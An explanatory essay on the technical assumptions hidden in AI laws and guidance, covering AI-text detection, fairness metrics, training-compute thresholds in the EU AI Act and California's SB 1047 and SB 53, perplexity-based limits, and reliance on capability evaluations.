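# Unstated technical premises in AI bills, laws and guidance

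## What a technical premise is and how a bill comes to rest on one

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly govern how companies train and test software, label its output and answer for the harm it causes. These laws depend on technical premises, which are claims about what the software and the tools for inspecting it can do. For example, a rule that developers must test a model for dangerous abilities works only if tests find those abilities, and a right to have one's data removed from a model works only if engineers can remove it. Drafters seldom write these premises down, and researchers dispute many of them. Since the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and American states and cities began to pass their own laws, a growing number of companies have had duties that depend on such premises.

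### One clause taken apart

An invented clause might read, "Developers shall ensure outputs are detectable." Its aim is presumably to let people find out whether a machine made the picture or essay in front of them. Much has to be true for the clause to achieve that.

Detecting AI output requires a signal. Either the output differs from human work in ways that software can pick up, or the developer can plant a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a detector with the right key can find. The signal has to survive ordinary edits, such as cropping a picture or rewording a paragraph. The developer also has to keep control of it, which is doubtful where the company publishes the model itself and any user can delete the lines of code that add the watermark. Someone outside the company also needs the detector.

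The detector also has to be right about human work, and even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose a university runs 100,000 essays through a detector, and machines wrote 5,000 of them. The detector catches 95 per cent of the machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It then flags 4,750 machine essays and 950 human ones, so about one accused student in six is innocent.

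The clause states none of this. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a paper by lawyers and computer scientists, most of them at Stanford University, called the ability to watermark AI output reliably "heavily disputed, particularly for text". It added that existing tools for spotting AI-written text were inaccurate and biased against non-native English speakers.

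A technical premise is a factual claim about what technology can do that must be true for a legal provision to work. The claim may be true, false, or true only within limits. For example, a watermark in text might survive cropping but not rewording.

Value judgements, definitions and forecasts in a bill resemble technical premises. The claim that people deserve to know what a machine made is a value judgement, and no experiment bears on it. A definition of "output" as text, images, audio and video stipulates how the statute will use the word, so it can be badly chosen but not false. The belief that detectors will be good enough in three years is a forecast. Legislators sometimes base a law on a forecast deliberately, which lawyers call technology-forcing, but problems arise when a drafter mistakes the forecast for a present fact.

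A provision can also mix a value judgement with a technical premise, and fairness is the best-known example. A rule that a hiring system must "not discriminate" does not specify which of several statistical measures counts, and choosing among them is a value judgement. A drafter who requires all of them also adopts the technical premise that one system can satisfy them together. Guha and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that certain definitions of fairness cannot hold at the same time.

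Suppose the system screens two groups of 1,000 applicants, with 500 suitable people in the first and 200 in the second. In both groups it finds 80 per cent of the suitable people, and 80 per cent of those it picks are suitable. But it picks 100 of the 500 unsuitable people in the first group and 40 of the 800 in the second. Its false positive rate, the share of unsuitable people it wrongly picks, is therefore 20 per cent for the first group and 5 per cent for the second. As long as the groups have different shares of suitable people and the system makes mistakes, better engineering cannot equalise all three figures.

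### Three tests

Guha and colleagues ask whether compliance with a proposal is feasible and whether it would materially reduce the harm at a feasible cost. Splitting the feasibility question helps, because a company may be able to do something that nobody else can confirm. The three resulting tests are whether the regulated party can perform the duty, whether someone else can check compliance, and whether compliance achieves the aim.

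A provision can pass one of these tests and fail another. A developer who kept records can comply with a duty to disclose where training data came from, but checking the disclosure is harder because much of the data comes from outside suppliers. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) describe verifying such information without direct access to the data as an unsolved research problem. They also point out that a system may have changed by the time a human assessor finishes with it. Checking was also a weakness in food labelling. American agencies gave up random sampling of products, and in 1994 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry.

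EU legislation on genetically modified crops set a rule that producers could follow and inspectors could check, but it missed its aim. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) recounts how the legislation targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations, to breed commercially useful altered crops. According to the paper, these crops may be as risky as the ones the law was about, or riskier.

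The reverse also happens. A duty never to output a false statement is easy to check, because a single wrong answer proves a breach, but no developer knows how to comply with it.

### Where in the text a premise can sit

Any operative part of a text can rest on a technical premise, though the duty is the most obvious place to look for one. Suppose drafters expand the detectability clause into a short bill.

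| Part of the text | Example | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "'AI-generated' means made by AI without substantial human editing." | The finished file shows how much a human edited it. |
| Threshold | "This Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations." | The amount of computation used in training tracks the harm. |
| Duty | "Developers shall ensure outputs are detectable." | A signal exists and survives ordinary editing. |
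| Means of checking | "An independent auditor shall certify the detection rate each year." | A rate measured in a laboratory holds in everyday use. |
| Remedy | "A court may order the developer to remove the claimant's works from the model." | Engineers can remove the influence of chosen works from a trained model. |

Readers most easily miss a premise in a definition, because it looks like a mere stipulation. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven official, academic and industry texts on "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks of many steps with tools such as a web browser or a database. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, and a report from the European Commission both keep the term for several agents working under a coordinator. Yet a single model that runs in a loop, calls tools and acts on the results can wipe a database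 too. A legislature that copied the definition would leave that system out. (Osmond and Jego also insist that language models only predict the next word and do not reason, which many researchers would contest. Their point about single agents does not need it.)

How much a bad premise matters depends partly on the legal force of the text that rests on it. A bill binds nobody until the legislature passes it, and until then an amendment can easily fix it. Once passed, it becomes a statute, which regulators and courts enforce and usually only the legislature can rewrite. In guidance, an authority explains how it reads the law or how to comply with it. Guidance does not normally create duties, and the authority can revise it fairly quickly, but companies tend to follow it because the enforcer wrote it. A code of practice is a set of commitments that companies choose to sign, though some codes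 have legal effects. Under the AI Act, for example, a developer of general-purpose models can rely on an approved code to show that it meets its obligations.

### How premises get in

A bill can take on a technical premise by copying wording from another text. The AI Act covers systems designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". Osmond and Jego document that the same words appear in the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses close to the same wording in its recommendation on AI. They think the phrase is mistaken because a model becomes an agent when engineers change how they build the system around it, not by degrees. That is disputable, since engineers can give an agent more or fewer permissions. But a drafter who copies the phrase adopts one side of the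 dispute, probably without having heard the other.

New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software is a numerical example. Guha and colleagues trace its measure of bias to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "eighty percent rule," under which a selection rate for any group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate suggests discrimination. The city adopted this ratio but not the later steps of an employment-law dispute, in which the employer can plead business necessity and the plaintiff can propose a less discriminatory method.

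A premise can also enter a bill through testimony. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. In a thematic analysis of some 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, Leach marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them by the beliefs they expressed. Three beliefs kept coming up among industry witnesses and then among senators: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve American values and interests.

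Some of the witnesses' caution about technical premises was lost between the hearings. At the first, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company hoped one day to build tools that would help with climate change and cancer, but added: "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. The idea that AI development can't be stopped spread in much the same way. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA told senators that the genie was out of the bottle, a metaphor Senator Cory Booker had also used, and Blumenthal set aside experts' calls for a pause in development with "I don't think it's going to happen". His forecast removed a policy option from discussion much as a fact would have.

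Leach gives representative quotations but no counts, so the study shows that hedges disappeared in particular exchanges but not how often this happened. Leach is also a declared critic of the industry. In one place Leach writes that ten of sixteen participants were industry representatives, which does not match the 21 witnesses. By the paper's own list, about half of the 21 belonged to the industry, counting professors such as Yoshua Bengio whom Leach classes as both academic and industry.

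Witnesses also propose regulatory tools. Altman recommended licensing and independent audits to the same subcommittee, and later in 2023 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published a framework that would require companies to have a licence for "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models". The order of events does not prove that Altman's testimony led to the framework.

A bill can also come to rest on a technical premise less visibly, by relying on evaluation tools that worked on an older kind of AI. Predictive AI does one job, such as scoring loan applicants. Its developers train it on some past cases with known outcomes, then check its predictions against the outcomes of the rest. Wang and Barocas argue that this arrangement led regulators to expect an evaluation to measure a system against its actual purpose, cover the situations the system will meet, and give the same result when a second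 evaluator repeats it. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, has no single purpose to test against. Evaluators test general abilities instead, often with multiple-choice questions that barely resemble what users do, and the results change with the wording of the request and with any further training by a customer.

Wang and Barocas use the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling critical harm. They object that harm also depends on who uses the model, for what, and in which organisation, which a test of the model alone leaves out. This objection is strong against a general verdict that a model is safe, but weaker against a test for one specified task, such as finding a flaw in a given piece of software, because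 the evaluator then has a definite target.

A second assumption carried over from predictive AI is about responsibility. The maker of a loan-scoring model usually knows the lender and the use. The maker of a general model may never hear of the firm that adapts it, and so may lack the knowledge that a duty to foresee harm requires. Under the AI Act, a firm that substantially modifies a system takes on the provider's legal duties. That works as long as someone can tell afterwards whose change caused the harm. Wang and Barocas doubt that anyone can, because adaptation alters the model itself and nobody can separate it into its parts again.

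Finally, a drafter can leave the hard question to a technical standard that nobody has written yet. The bill then rests on the premise that experts will agree on something measurable before the duty takes effect.

### Premises built into the regulatory tools

Some premises come with the choice of regulatory tool, before anyone drafts a clause. Guha and colleagues examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, the four tools that dominate American proposals. They considered whether each is technically feasible, meaning that consensus engineering solutions are available, and institutionally feasible, meaning that the government has the capacity to run the scheme. A method can work before the field agrees on it, so a tool that fails this test of technical feasibility may still be possible.

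A legal requirement may be hard to meet because the technology doesn't exist, because experts disagree about what to measure, or because the available method damages something else the law protects. A requirement that every AI system explain its predictions faces all three problems. Existing methods work poorly on the most advanced models, researchers haven't agreed on what a good explanation is, and models that are easier to explain can be less accurate.

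Disclosure can fail even though it looks like the easiest of the four to require, since the regulator only has to say what companies must publish. Some of what regulators ask for may be unknowable. Federal guidelines on impact assessment tell developers to outline a project's potential impacts, and Guha and colleagues question whether developers can predict them. Institutions can also fail to produce a simple list. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish inventories of their own AI uses, and at most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI did so. Customs and Border Protection left out its facial recognition system until academics noticed. The article concludes that disclosure helps when the recipient can understand it, act on it and verify it, and that measured performance is more useful than details of how a system was built. For example, Meta trained a language model,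 Galactica, on carefully chosen scientific writing, but it still produced false science.

Under a registration rule, it is hard to decide who must register. Researchers have no agreed way to measure dangerous capability, and a model can gain abilities after release through further training, cleverer prompts or added software. Regulators can easily apply a threshold based on size or computation, but it may not correspond to risk. Enforcement may also be weak. Sponsors of clinical trials in the US must report their results to a federal database, but in one sample almost 55 per cent of trials broke the rules while officials held back from penalties. Guha and colleagues see registration as worthwhile mainly where the information informs a decision that government will actually make.

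Licensing requires all of that and a pass mark as well. Crash tests work because engineers know how cars crash, but nobody knows the full range of uses of a general-purpose model when it is released. Each update also raises the question of whether the developer must apply again. Licensing is possible for AI with a narrow purpose: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024. The paper is most sceptical about licensing general models, and warns that licences may mainly protect companies already in the market.

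Auditors need a clear standard to audit against. New York City twice postponed enforcement of its hiring law amid requests to clarify what the required audit involved. Even with a standard, auditors can disagree. In a study of health inspections, inspectors looking at identical conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time on whether to cite a major violation. A company that picks its auditor can also shape the result. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit but showed the report only to people who signed a non-disclosure agreement. Guha and colleagues conclude that audits suit separate, well-defined systems better than whole platforms, and that a public body should oversee the auditors, as one has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal.

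The article is dated in places. It argues that a law can aim at the wrong target by showing that a chatbot's answers about pandemic viruses are much like Wikipedia's, but the chatbot dates from 2023, so the comparison cannot settle what later models add. The main recommendation holds up better. Guha and colleagues recommend that government collect reports of harm from AI systems, as the FDA does for drugs, before building heavier regulation, because collecting reports requires little technical agreement in advance. This recommendation also assumes that somebody notices the harm and connects it with the AI system, and they concede that some kinds of harm are easier to ascertain than others.

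## Training compute as a measure of how dangerous a model is

A law aimed at the most powerful AI models needs a way to identify them. Drafters in Europe and the United States have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Legislators use training compute as a proxy, a measurable substitute for their actual concern, which is large-scale harm. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

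### The thresholds and how they spread

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but it can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

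The American threshold is ten times higher and was first set by Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report on any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that the order was designed to cover future models. As of July 2024, no company had officially reported a model that large.

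California's SB 1047 copied the threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" from Executive Order 14110 and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting to the use of size and cost as proxies for danger. He wrote, "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", and warned that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

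A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold but different duties. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* recounts how Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of both bills, rewrote SB 53 after an expert report that emphasized transparency. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and report information, while SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. The objection in the veto message applies to both bills, but a badly placed threshold does less damage under SB 53 because the duties it triggers are lighter.

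SB 53 replaced the cost test with a revenue test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that every developer above the compute threshold must publish basic facts about its model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and report the risk assessments they make under it. Revenue is a proxy for the ability to pay for compliance, but a start-up that trains a very large model with investors' money may have almost no revenue.

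New York's RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025 with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a $100 million cost test like the one in SB 1047. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul then brought it close to California's text, including the $500 million revenue test. Illinois's SB 315 also combines 10²⁶ operations with a revenue test, and it requires developers to commission independent audits. All three states now assign duties using a compute threshold that federal officials chose in 2023 to be above every known model.

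Laws that use a training compute threshold to identify dangerous models work only if danger rises at least roughly with compute, someone can count the compute, and the threshold keeps separating the same kinds of model as the technology changes.

### Counting the operations

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to process the token, then needs about four more operations to work out how the parameter should change.

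Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one. EU law therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, although California's frontier laws don't cover it. Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶.

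The other method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At full speed, about 53,000 of these chips would take a week to perform 10²⁵ operations. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so this method also needs an estimate of how busy they were. The Commission accepts either method, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

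Both methods are simple enough for a developer that kept records, but outsiders can get the estimate badly wrong. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the parameters in use, a third of the EU threshold. Someone who used the total number of parameters would get 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and conclude that the model was far above the threshold.

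### What the formula leaves uncertain

The formula describes pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of what makes recent models useful comes from later training, especially reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Producing these attempts takes many operations that D does not account for.

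In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended excluding compute used after pretraining. They argued that the research linking compute to performance concerned pretraining, that later stages usually added about 1 per cent to the total (14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew), and that re-measuring every adapted version would be a heavy burden. But a recital of the AI Act counts pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

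The legislators look wiser on this point. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A regulator who looked only at pretraining would have seen two similar models. But counting the later stages helps only to the extent that they use a lot of compute. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. By those estimates, a model with Llama 3.1's compute and no such improvements could come to perform like one trained with between 1.9 × 10²⁶ and 7.6 × 10²⁶ operations, well over the American threshold, with almost no change in its official compute count.

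It can be unclear whether a model's training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model of Llama 3.1's size would need about 8 × 10²³ operations to write a trillion tokens, or 2 per cent of its own training compute. If the developer keeps only the best tenth of the tokens, ending up with a trillion takes ten times as much compute, and the total depends on whether the compute used to write the discarded text counts.

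Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, which takes much less compute than building the same abilities from scratch. The European Commission tries to account for this in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), anyone who distils a model, or compresses it by storing its parameters less precisely, must take into account the operations that went into the original. The rule is easy to apply when a company distils its own model, but a firm that distils a competitor's model through its public interface may not know how much compute the competitor used.

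Fine-tuning by other firms raises the same difficulty. A firm that changes somebody else's model enough takes on the provider's duties. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the guidelines give an indicative test of what is enough, which is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts typical fine-tuning at less than 1 per cent of pretraining compute, so most firms will use less than a thirtieth of the compute needed to meet the test. The test's technical premise is therefore that modifications using little compute do not much change what a model can do. A firm that used little compute to remove a model's safety training would be a counterexample.

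Finally, none of these thresholds counts the compute spent when people use a model. A model can reason at length before it answers, or produce a hundred answers from which software picks the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how such techniques can change a model's risk without adding to its training compute. Drafters could hardly have included the compute spent in use in a figure that a developer must know before release, since the amount depends on the user.

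### Whether the line keeps its meaning

Developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined the results of many tests into one scale, compared models' scores with the compute used to train them, and estimated that reaching a given capability takes about six times less compute every year. At that rate, an ability that required 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 would require about 5 × 10²³ in late 2026, which is below both thresholds. A new model as good as Llama 3.1 405B would fall below the EU threshold about nine months after the original.

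In December 2024, five months after releasing Llama 3.1 405B, Meta released Llama 3.3 and reported that it performed much like the earlier model. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the formula, its training compute was about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If Llama 3.1 405B was dangerous enough to need the EU's attention, it is hard to see why a model that performs about as well was not.

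The rate is disputed. The essay *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates a rate ten times Epoch AI's. A commenter objected that the result was largely driven by two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without them, the commenter expected the estimate to fall to about what earlier work had found. This is a fair objection to using 60 as a measure of progress in training methods. It matters less for a compute threshold, where the concern is how soon a model below the threshold can match an earlier one above it. That happens sooner when the earlier model used compute inefficiently.

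Closed developers usually publish neither N nor D, so outsiders can seldom place the leading models of 2026 precisely. The clearest examples of models below the 10²⁵ threshold are older and open. DeepSeek built R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, on DeepSeek-V3 and reported results on mathematics and coding comparable to those of OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available. R1 too was under the threshold, unless its additional training used twice as much compute as V3's pretraining.

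As training budgets rise, more models exceed any fixed compute threshold. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model on sale in the EU whose developer had officially reported using more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a handful that outsiders believed had exceeded that amount. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more ordinary models while still missing efficient ones that perform as well as the frontier models of a year or two earlier.

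### The case for a cheap first filter

Heim and Koessler are aware of most of these problems but still defend thresholds. They describe a chain in which training compute correlates with loss (how badly a model predicts text), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They argue that it should therefore trigger only light duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model, and that the test results should decide whether more demanding ones follow.

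As a rough filter, they argue, training compute has advantages that better measures of risk lack. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when a regulator can still ask for precautions such as protection against theft. Cloud companies can confirm it without seeing the model. Developers can't easily evade a threshold by using less compute, because with a given method that yields a weaker model. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. On their optimistic assumptions about chip rental, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million. Other fields use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although a smaller platform may do more harm.

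Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) calls compute thresholds, as governments have set them, "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker observes that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number, and that some known harms, such as toxic output and the leaking of memorised personal data, appear in models trained with far less compute. Researchers have also been poor at predicting which abilities emerge at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place.

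The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is meant "to capture the most advanced models", and that training at that level was estimated to cost tens of millions of euros. This explains how the threshold picks out the leading models of 2024, but does not connect 10²⁵ operations with any particular danger.

Much of Hooker's evidence that small models overtake large ones compares numbers of parameters, but the laws count operations. A small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one. One of Hooker's examples also holds for compute. Falcon 180B, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, used about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, used about 7 × 10²³ and still outperformed it. So a model can outperform another that used five times as much compute and was released less than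 a year earlier. This is weaker evidence against the idea that compute predicts ability across gaps of a hundredfold or more, which is what a first filter mostly relies on.

In hindsight, the weakest part of Heim and Koessler's argument is their forecast that improvements after pretraining would not let a model skip several generations of scaling. GPT-4o and o3 are hard to reconcile with that forecast. The filter argument also justifies accepting false alarms much better than it justifies accepting misses. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork and testing, but a dangerous model below it never reaches the second stage. The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate such models, while California's definition has no equivalent.

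Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts each year to cover a set percentile of new models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Using a percentile keeps the number of regulated models manageable. But it always covers some new models, whether or not they are dangerous, and it stops covering last year's models even though they are as capable as before.

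### Powers to change the number

The texts provide for the number going out of date. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. A delegated act is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, so it is much quicker than amending the Act. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. By then the duties had applied for almost a year. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the power to fine companies that break the duties began six days later.

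Biden's order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. That power went unused, and the threshold was still 10²⁶ operations when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. SB 53 gives California's Department of Technology a weaker role. The department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can act on the advice.

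A regulator with the power to change a compute threshold still has to know whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since models then need less compute to reach the same ability. Cheaper chips, and evidence that the models already covered are harmless, are reasons to raise it. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the "most advanced" models, which suggests that the EU threshold should rise with the frontier. Raising it keeps the list of covered models short, but also drops models that were worrying enough to regulate two years earlier.

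### Perplexity in place of compute

In late 2026 the leading companies began to argue about a different proxy, perplexity. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki 2026), proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and agree on common limits based partly on it. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Eight days later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin 2026) reports that they backed perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ".

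Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. At one half, the perplexity is 2. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss in Heim and Koessler's chain, so a limit on perplexity skips the chain's first link. A developer that finds a way to train the same model with a sixth of the compute gets no advantage under it.

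*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the research organisation METR, analysed OpenAI's own figures for 13 of its models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. A perplexity limit would therefore have registered hardly any of that progress.

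Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve, offered to work on shared measures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but also stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning and wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Lorica summarises two of Anthropic's worries, that companies held back in pretraining would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and that they could use the wait to find better ways to train models. The shift to reinforcement learning is the more serious worry, because the limit would then change how companies build their models, possibly for the worse.

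Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game a limit on pre-training perplexity. For example, a model that never uses the letter "Z" could be extremely capable and still score badly on ordinary text, because it would fail at every word containing a "z". They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development. They say Pachocki had already conceded several difficulties, including that scores are hard to compare between companies and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

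A perplexity limit would also be harder for outsiders to check than a compute threshold. A cloud company can confirm how many chips a customer ran and for how long, although someone else would have to confirm this for a developer with its own data centres. An inspector checking a perplexity score needs the model itself and a body of text that the developer has not trained on. OpenAI measured its 13 models on a private sample of its own code. Altman and Brockman do not say in their post where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

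## Safety tests as proof that a model lacks dangerous capabilities

A compute threshold only selects which models to examine more closely. To examine them, lawmakers mostly rely on capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a specified task, usually a dangerous one such as breaking into a company's network or helping a novice grow a virus. A model that succeeds has the capability. Laws also attach consequences to a model's failure at the task, and this relies on the unstated technical premise that a model lacks a capability if testers fail to find it.

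### What the laws require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires developers to evaluate such models under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, object that the Act makes evaluation compulsory but leaves developers to decide what it technically involves. The clause also presupposes that standardised protocols exist, but they were still being developed in July 2026. That month, Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gave evaluators step-by-step guidance on designing and running tests, but only for tests that are graded automatically.

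Developers can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard appears. Such a standard is a European technical standard that gives those who follow it a presumption of compliance. The code's safety part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is far more detailed than the Act. For each major risk, signatories define tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may go ahead only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable", and they decide this themselves. To place a model below a tier, a developer must conclude that it lacks the capabilities in that tier, and the main evidence is usually tests that the model failed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could start demanding access to models and ordering recalls on 2 August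 2026.

California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires less. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The developer chooses the tests and the pass mark, but it must follow its framework. By default, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

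The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would make participation in testing a condition of release. The Department of Energy would run the testing programme, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the fine for non-compliance as at least $1 million a day. Accounts of the bill differ on what developers would have to do. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a ban on deployment until a model meets safety criteria. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a favourable analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a duty to disclose information before deployment. The difference matters because disclosure can be useful even if the tests are too weak to make passing them meaningful.

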